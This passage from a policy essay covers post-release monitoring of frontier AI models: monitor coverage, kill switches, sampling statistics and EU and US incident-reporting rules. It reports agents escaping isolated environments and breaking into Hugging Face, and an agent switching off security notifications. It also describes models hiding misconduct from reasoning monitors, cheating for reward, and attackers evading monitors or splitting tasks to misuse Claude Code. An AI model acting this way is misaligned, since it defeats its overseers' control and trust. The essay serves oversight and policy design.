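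None of these layers can detect misbehaviour in activity it doesn't cover. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't running its misbehaviour monitors on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. METR and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's monitoring system that month, estimated that it could check only about 75% to 94% of internal agent activity from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If a monitor catches 60% of the misbehaviour in the activity it examines, but examines only 75% of the activity, it catches 45% overall.

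OpenAI has since expanded the system, which now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all use of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI staff, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. METR and Redwood did not assess the expanded version.

Customers get a more limited version, which covers their use of tools with models at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that this version doesn't cover some requests from outside software. The system can pause the conversation and show the user what happened, and a business can have the alerts sent to its own security team, but suspicious cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's staff. Alerting the customer is sensible when an agent has disobeyed an honest user. It wouldn't stop a user who wanted the agent to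 attack someone, so OpenAI also needs its separate systems for detecting misuse.

### Speed, cost and a replay of July's attack

OpenAI says that its monitors detected September's breach of the network barriers within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An agent acting every ten seconds could take 108 actions in those 18 minutes. The company can automatically pause some work after a critical alert. In October it was still building a safeguard to pause work if nobody dismissed such an alert within 30 minutes, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* had described an automatic halt as already part of the system.

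The Control Room system stops a research job within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Raj reports that OpenAI has other ways to take down the models it serves to customers.

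Cutting off a model's output doesn't reverse its earlier actions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that other software in the job may also keep running. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the switch or how many false alarms have triggered it.

According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, OpenAI puts the extra computing power for monitored work at about 20%, though this varies with the type of work. If a company monitored half of its computing, its total computing use would rise by about 10%.

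In OpenAI's replay of the July records, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. The company believes its staff could then have stopped them before they reached any outside service. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and invented records but did not publish the detection rates.

A blind trial would be more convincing than a replay of a known case. Outsiders could stage incidents and mix the records of them into ordinary activity without telling the monitoring team. If the monitors caught all 29 of a varied set of 29 incidents, OpenAI could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of incidents like those. Catching a single staged incident would be consistent with a monitor that catches only 1 in 20. The ordinary records would also show how often the monitors raise false alarms.

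OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from keeping urgent alerts on at all hours for every kind of work. The 15-minute detection time is much less useful if staff don't respond to an alert until morning.

Monitoring can also teach a model to hide misconduct. If a model loses reward in training whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it. OpenAI has seen this happen, so it doesn't reduce the reward when a monitor flags misconduct. But this means a model can still earn a reward for cheating until someone fixes the task that allowed it.

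### What OpenAI has learned from real work

OpenAI's own staff have supplied much of the published evidence about unintended behaviour in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. A tester might never have thought to combine that instruction with security notifications.

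According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had missed, and the company turned those failures into new tests.

Models can also behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is trying to measure respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, which had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real work, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they didn't predict how often each one would ignore a warning.

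OpenAI acknowledges several limits to this evidence. Its researchers don't work like most customers, so a fault that is common in a hospital might never appear in OpenAI's offices. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. A rare failure may take a long time to appear.

Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Even if a court accepts that number, it will depend partly on how carefully OpenAI looked for incidents, since a company with no monitors might have recorded none.

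### What a clean sample can prove

An invented example shows how much harm a clean result can leave undetected. A developer picks 100,000 sessions at random and checks them with a monitor that catches 60% of harmful sessions. It finds none. If a fraction r of all sessions is harmful, the chance of this result is

(1 − 0.6r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when r is about

3 ÷ (0.6 × 100,000) = 1 in 20,000.

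The developer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 1 session in 20,000 is harmful. If customers hold a billion sessions a week, that limit allows for 50,000 harmful ones. The true number might be zero, but the developer can't establish that from the sample. To lower the limit to 50 a week, the developer would have to check 100 million sessions and again find no harmful ones.

The developer could instead check all billion sessions, but then false alarms become a problem. Suppose 50,000 sessions are harmful, and the monitor catches 30,000 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about a million false alerts, so only about 3% of alerts are true. At five minutes per alert, the developer would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. If only 500 sessions were harmful, about 1 alert in 3,300 would be true, and reviewers might stop taking alerts seriously.

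A second check can reduce this burden, which is the main reason for using layers. If an AI reviewer keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 27,000 true alerts and 10,000 false ones remain. That makes 73% of the remaining alerts true, and about 80 people could read them all. But the developer would miss 23,000 of the 50,000 harmful sessions, 3,000 more than with the first monitor alone.

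### Attackers adapt

These calculations assume that the monitor has the same chance of catching every harmful session, and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions may be roughly true of accidental faults, but they are bad assumptions for deliberate misuse, because attackers try different approaches and repeat the ones that work.

Suppose a criminal uses a model in ten harmful sessions. If the monitor had an independent 60% chance of catching each one, he would almost certainly get caught. But if he has found a disguise that gets past the monitor, it may work all ten times. He can also share it with others, so that thousands of harmful sessions go undetected for the same reason.

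The 60% figure may come from tests on clumsy or familiar attacks. If the monitor catches only 5% of sessions by people who have practised avoiding it, the same clean sample is consistent with up to 600,000 harmful sessions a week instead of 50,000. If it catches none of them, the sample sets no upper limit. Sampling more sessions would not fix this, but hiring skilled people to try to get past the monitor might help.

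In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers split the work into small tasks that seemed harmless on their own and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation while banning accounts and notifying victims. It could trace the whole operation because it had records that linked the separate tasks.

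OpenAI also publishes misuse reports, and its *Safety* page lists one from 8 October 2026 on what the company calls AI-enabled "false front" operations. Such reports help other developers look for the same methods, but they describe only the people a company caught. A rise in banned accounts could mean that misuse has grown or that detection has improved. If the number falls, criminals may have given up, moved to an open-weight model or learned to avoid the monitors.

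## What continuing evidence each decision-maker should demand

Evidence from after a release is worth collecting only if it could change a decision that someone can still make. The developer of a hosted model can widen or restrict access, repair the model or withdraw it. Some regulators can order these steps, an insurer can change its price at the next renewal, and a customer can stop using the model. A developer can't tell from a fall in the number of banned accounts whether to relax its safeguards or tighten them.

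Anyone who asks for evidence should be able to say which decision it bears on and what result would change that decision. The share of test attacks that get past a filter meets this standard, as a chart of rising usage rarely does, because a developer can commit in advance to stop adding customers if the share doubles.

### What developers already owe

The EU's code of practice links evidence to decisions more closely than the US state laws do. Under its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), a signatory must monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model.

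The developer uses this evidence to check its Model Report, in which it explains to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of them occurs, the developer has to reassess the risks and update the report, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A serious incident involving a similar model, even another developer's, can also require an update.

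California's duties are in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The table also includes the risk reports that Anthropic promises in its own policy.

| Rule | Event or document | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
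| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | For breaching the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
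| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above | As above |
| EU code | Updated Model Report for a developer's most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions | AI Office | As above |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
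| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | As above |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
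| RAISE Act | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | As above |
| RAISE Act | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every 3 months, or another agreed schedule | Department of Financial Services | As above |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report | Every 3 to 6 months | Board, trustees and the public | None in the policy |

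The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a fine of that size alone gives it little reason to report.

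Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. But Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, explains that late amendments brought the two laws closer together, and both now define a critical safety incident in the same way. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

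July's attack on Hugging Face shows why these definitions matter. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. The EU code lists cyberattacks as serious incidents, so if it covered this one, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. California's deadline would have been 4 August, but the attack caused no known injuries and may not have met the state's definition. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, but the attack might not have met that state's definition either.

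Even the EU's deadline would have done little to prevent the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered an earlier break-in on an internal service. If the code had required a report on that break-in, OpenAI could have filed it as late as 10 July, the day before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

After the first incident report, the EU code requires updates every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report analyzing its causes within 60 days of its resolution. In New York, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments are also optional under California's law. Officials in either state might therefore learn of an incident but never learn its cause.

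In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed stricter US rules, including a legal duty to publish regular risk reports, with at least one independent evaluator publishing a review of them. Anthropic has already promised to issue such reports, but that promise may be hard to enforce. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but Anthropic complies with that law through a different document from the policy that promises the reports.

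### Does the case for release still hold?

A developer's safety committee approves a model based on assumptions about its abilities, users and safeguards. The committee should ask for regular tests of those assumptions, especially the ones it listed as conditions for release.

Suppose the committee assumed that a filter would stop 95% of dangerous requests. Each week, testers try 400 new attacks, and about 20 should get through. If the committee investigates whenever more than 30 succeed, it will raise a false alarm in about 1 week in 100. If the share of successful attacks doubles to 10%, the committee will have about a 95% chance of noticing within a week. The testers must keep inventing attacks because criminals will keep inventing them too.

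For some risks, the committee depends almost entirely on evidence gathered after release. OpenAI believes that monitoring may address harmful manipulation, such as political influence campaigns, better than tests before launch. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess this risk. A committee that releases a model on this basis should decide in advance what number or size of campaigns would lead it to restrict the model.

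OpenAI's schedule for updating its Model Reports is also looser than the EU code's. Under the code, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and surroundings, including its tools, haven't changed. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report, and that it need not do so if the model's capabilities haven't "materially changed". That wording might not require an update for a model that had become more deceptive but not more capable, though OpenAI separately promises one if something undermines its case for release.

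The committee should also hear directly from employees, so that the board gets bad news that management hasn't summarised. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who assess or manage these risks an anonymous channel for complaints, and to share the complaints and responses with directors at least every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a complaint with a director accused in it.

### Raw records and error rates for auditors

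To check whether a developer's monitors work, auditors need random samples of the underlying records and three figures for each monitor: how much activity it covers, how much misbehaviour it misses in blind trials, and how often it raises false alarms.

The EU code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are too few to check its quality. If the software malfunctioned in a tenth of the attempts, five samples would have a 41% chance of including a malfunction, while 50 would have a 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should when a release depends heavily on one result.

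Customers' conversations raise a privacy problem that test records mostly don't. An auditor can start with records of internal use and with customers who have agreed to take part. For other customers, the developer could supply counts, and the auditor could check the counting method on artificial conversations. If the counts are alarming, the auditor may need to see real conversations under strict controls.

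Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. The EU code forbids signatories to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules on testing and disclosure. It also normally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days, which gives the developer time to fix a security flaw without letting it suppress the findings. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect evaluation companies.

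### Incidents, near misses and changes for regulators

Regulators should hear about near misses as well as serious incidents. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report every near miss, but they must include relevant patterns when they report a serious incident. Officials can then use the information to prevent later incidents, but not the one being reported.

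However, a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm the regulator with trivial ones. Suppose ten developers each send 300 full reports a month, and each report takes half an hour to read. That would keep about ten officials busy full-time. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a 2025 statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the code supported a staff of 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. Reading the reports would occupy a tenth of that staff. If each developer instead sent monthly totals and described its ten most serious cases, one official could read the descriptions in about a week and a half. The regulator could also examine a few other cases at random to check that developers weren't hiding serious ones in the totals.

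Reporting duties may also discourage developers from looking for incidents. The deadlines start only once a company knows, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. It also avoids creating documents that a prosecutor could use against it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which refers to 80 incidents, may make other companies more cautious about what they write down.

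US aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which isn't their regulator and removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as it involved no crime or accident. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports each year. Unlike pilots, who may die in a crash, AI developers can profit from the risks they take. Any protection for them should therefore cover the act of reporting and leave them liable for any harm they cause.

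The EU code partly addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with data protection law, under which a company that reports a breach doesn't automatically face sanctions, but cautions that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. A regulator could also test whether developers are looking for incidents by having outsiders stage some. If a company notices only ten of 60, its low number of reports may mean it is missing real incidents too.

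Third, regulators need prompt notice of changes that weaken the case for release, even if nothing has gone wrong. The EU code gives the example of a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A regulator told of such a change could ask for other safeguards before an incident occurs.

Regulators should be kept informed even where commercial secrecy is a reason to limit who else reads these reports. The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. California will publish anonymous totals from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, so residents may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies'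 models were involved.

### Loss figures for insurers and warnings for customers

An insurer needs to know how often people use a model as well as how often it causes a loss. Suppose one company's payment agents make 2 million payments a year and produce 12 claims, while another's make 15 million payments and produce 30 claims. The first company has three times as many claims per payment, which the insurer couldn't tell from the number of claims alone.

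To compare such figures, insurers would need to agree on what counts as a claim and to record the model version, the safeguards and whether a person approved the agent's actions. They should also record how many of their customers depend on each model, so that they can estimate correlated claims. An independent body could pool the figures without naming customers.

Customers need warning before a new version of a model replaces the old one. A bank that uses a model for loans, for example, should have time to repeat its own tests. California and New York require developers to publish a report before or at the same time as they release a substantially modified version, which could leave the bank with no time. A contract could give it 30 days with both versions available, except when the developer urgently needs to fix a dangerous fault.

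The bank should also hear from the developer about known faults that could affect its use of the model, and should tell the developer about faults it finds. It can't rely on state incident reports, because they are confidential. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers, but that guidance doesn't cover the reports that developers of general-purpose models must make.

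### A schedule for an imagined model

Suppose a large developer launches a hosted model in February 2027. The developer has signed the EU code and is subject to both state laws. It gives 50 partners access on the first day and plans to open the model to all customers after a month. After six months, it will consider publishing the weights. The partners use the model for real work, so the first day counts as deployment under California law. It wouldn't if they were only testing the model.

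In the schedule below, "inference" marks suggestions that would fill gaps in the existing rules.

| Time | Evidence due | Recipient | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Model Report, including the conditions that would undermine it | AI Office | EU code, which may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if an interim report arrives first |
| First day | Summary of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | Public | State law |
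| First day | Starting results for filters and monitors, and a named person for each trigger | Safety committee and auditors | Inference |
| One week | First weekly filter test, and a human review of 500 random sessions for unexpected uses | Safety committee | Inference |
| One month | Results of 60 staged incidents, with samples of the records | Safety committee and auditors | Inference |
| One month | Near-miss totals and the most serious cases | Regulators | Inference |
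| One month | Known faults for customers, and claims and usage figures for insurers | Customers and insurers | Inference |
| Six months | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | AI Office | EU code |
| Six months | Risk report with an independent review | Public | Anthropic's proposal; its own policy already promises the report |
| Before a major change | New risk assessment and updated Model Report | AI Office, within 5 business days of the developer confirming the update | EU code |
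| Before a major change | 30 days' notice and access to both versions | Customers | Inference |

The three-monthly summaries of internal use and the incident deadlines would apply throughout. After a serious incident, the developer would also have to stop deleting the relevant records. The EU code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but that won't help if they have already deleted the conversations.

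### When to restrict or withdraw the model

The EU code tells developers to restrict or withdraw a model "as necessary" but gives no numbers. A developer can set its own by comparing the cost of a restriction with the harm it would prevent. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a day's restriction would prevent if it is, and C the cost of that restriction. The developer should restrict the model if

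p × H > C.

If H is $100 million and the developer can switch off one tool at a cost of $3 million a day, it should do so when the danger is more than 3% likely to be real. Taking the whole model offline might cost $60 million a day, because hospitals and banks depend on it, and would make sense only above 60%. A developer should therefore build narrow controls before launch. Without them, it may hesitate to act on early evidence because its only option is too expensive.

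Vaccine regulators also act before they have proof. In July 1999, US health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after receiving 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. About 10,000 infants had received the vaccine in trials before approval, too few to settle whether it caused the obstruction. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Officials could act on so few reports partly because they knew roughly how many doses doctors had given and how common the condition normally was.

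For the imagined model, the triggers might look like this. All of them are inference.

| Trigger | Restriction | Who must act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 of 400 weekly attacks get past the filter | Add no customers until a larger test gives a better result | Head of safeguards | The same day |
| Monitors miss more than 6 of 60 staged incidents | Require human approval before agents act on outside systems | Head of monitoring | 24 hours |
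| An agent breaks into a system outside its task | Stop the job and switch off the tool it used for similar jobs | Incident manager on duty | 30 minutes |
| A new version does worse than the old one on a test that supported release | Return to the old version | Chief risk officer | 24 hours |
| Strong evidence that the model is helping someone prepare a mass-casualty attack | Close the account and block the ability for everyone, or withdraw the model if that isn't possible | Chief risk officer | One hour |

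Each role would have a named holder and a deputy for nights and weekends. New York already requires large developers to name three contacts to answer officials' questions, but it doesn't require that those contacts be able to stop a model. The EU code recommends a senior risk manager who isn't also responsible for research or products. That person would be a good choice to hold the power to withdraw a model, since a head of product would lose sales by using it.

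Any of these people should be able to impose a restriction alone, but only the safety committee should lift it, and only after seeing evidence that the repair worked. If the developer published the triggers in its California framework, the state could fine it for ignoring them. A cautious legal department might then prefer vaguer wording, so regulators may eventually have to require specific triggers.

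The six-month decision about open weights needs different evidence, because none of the restrictions in the table would work on downloaded copies. The committee should ask what skilled people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and should almost entirely disregard good results from filters and account monitoring. Under the EU code, independent evaluators should already have had access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so the committee could have their results before it decides.
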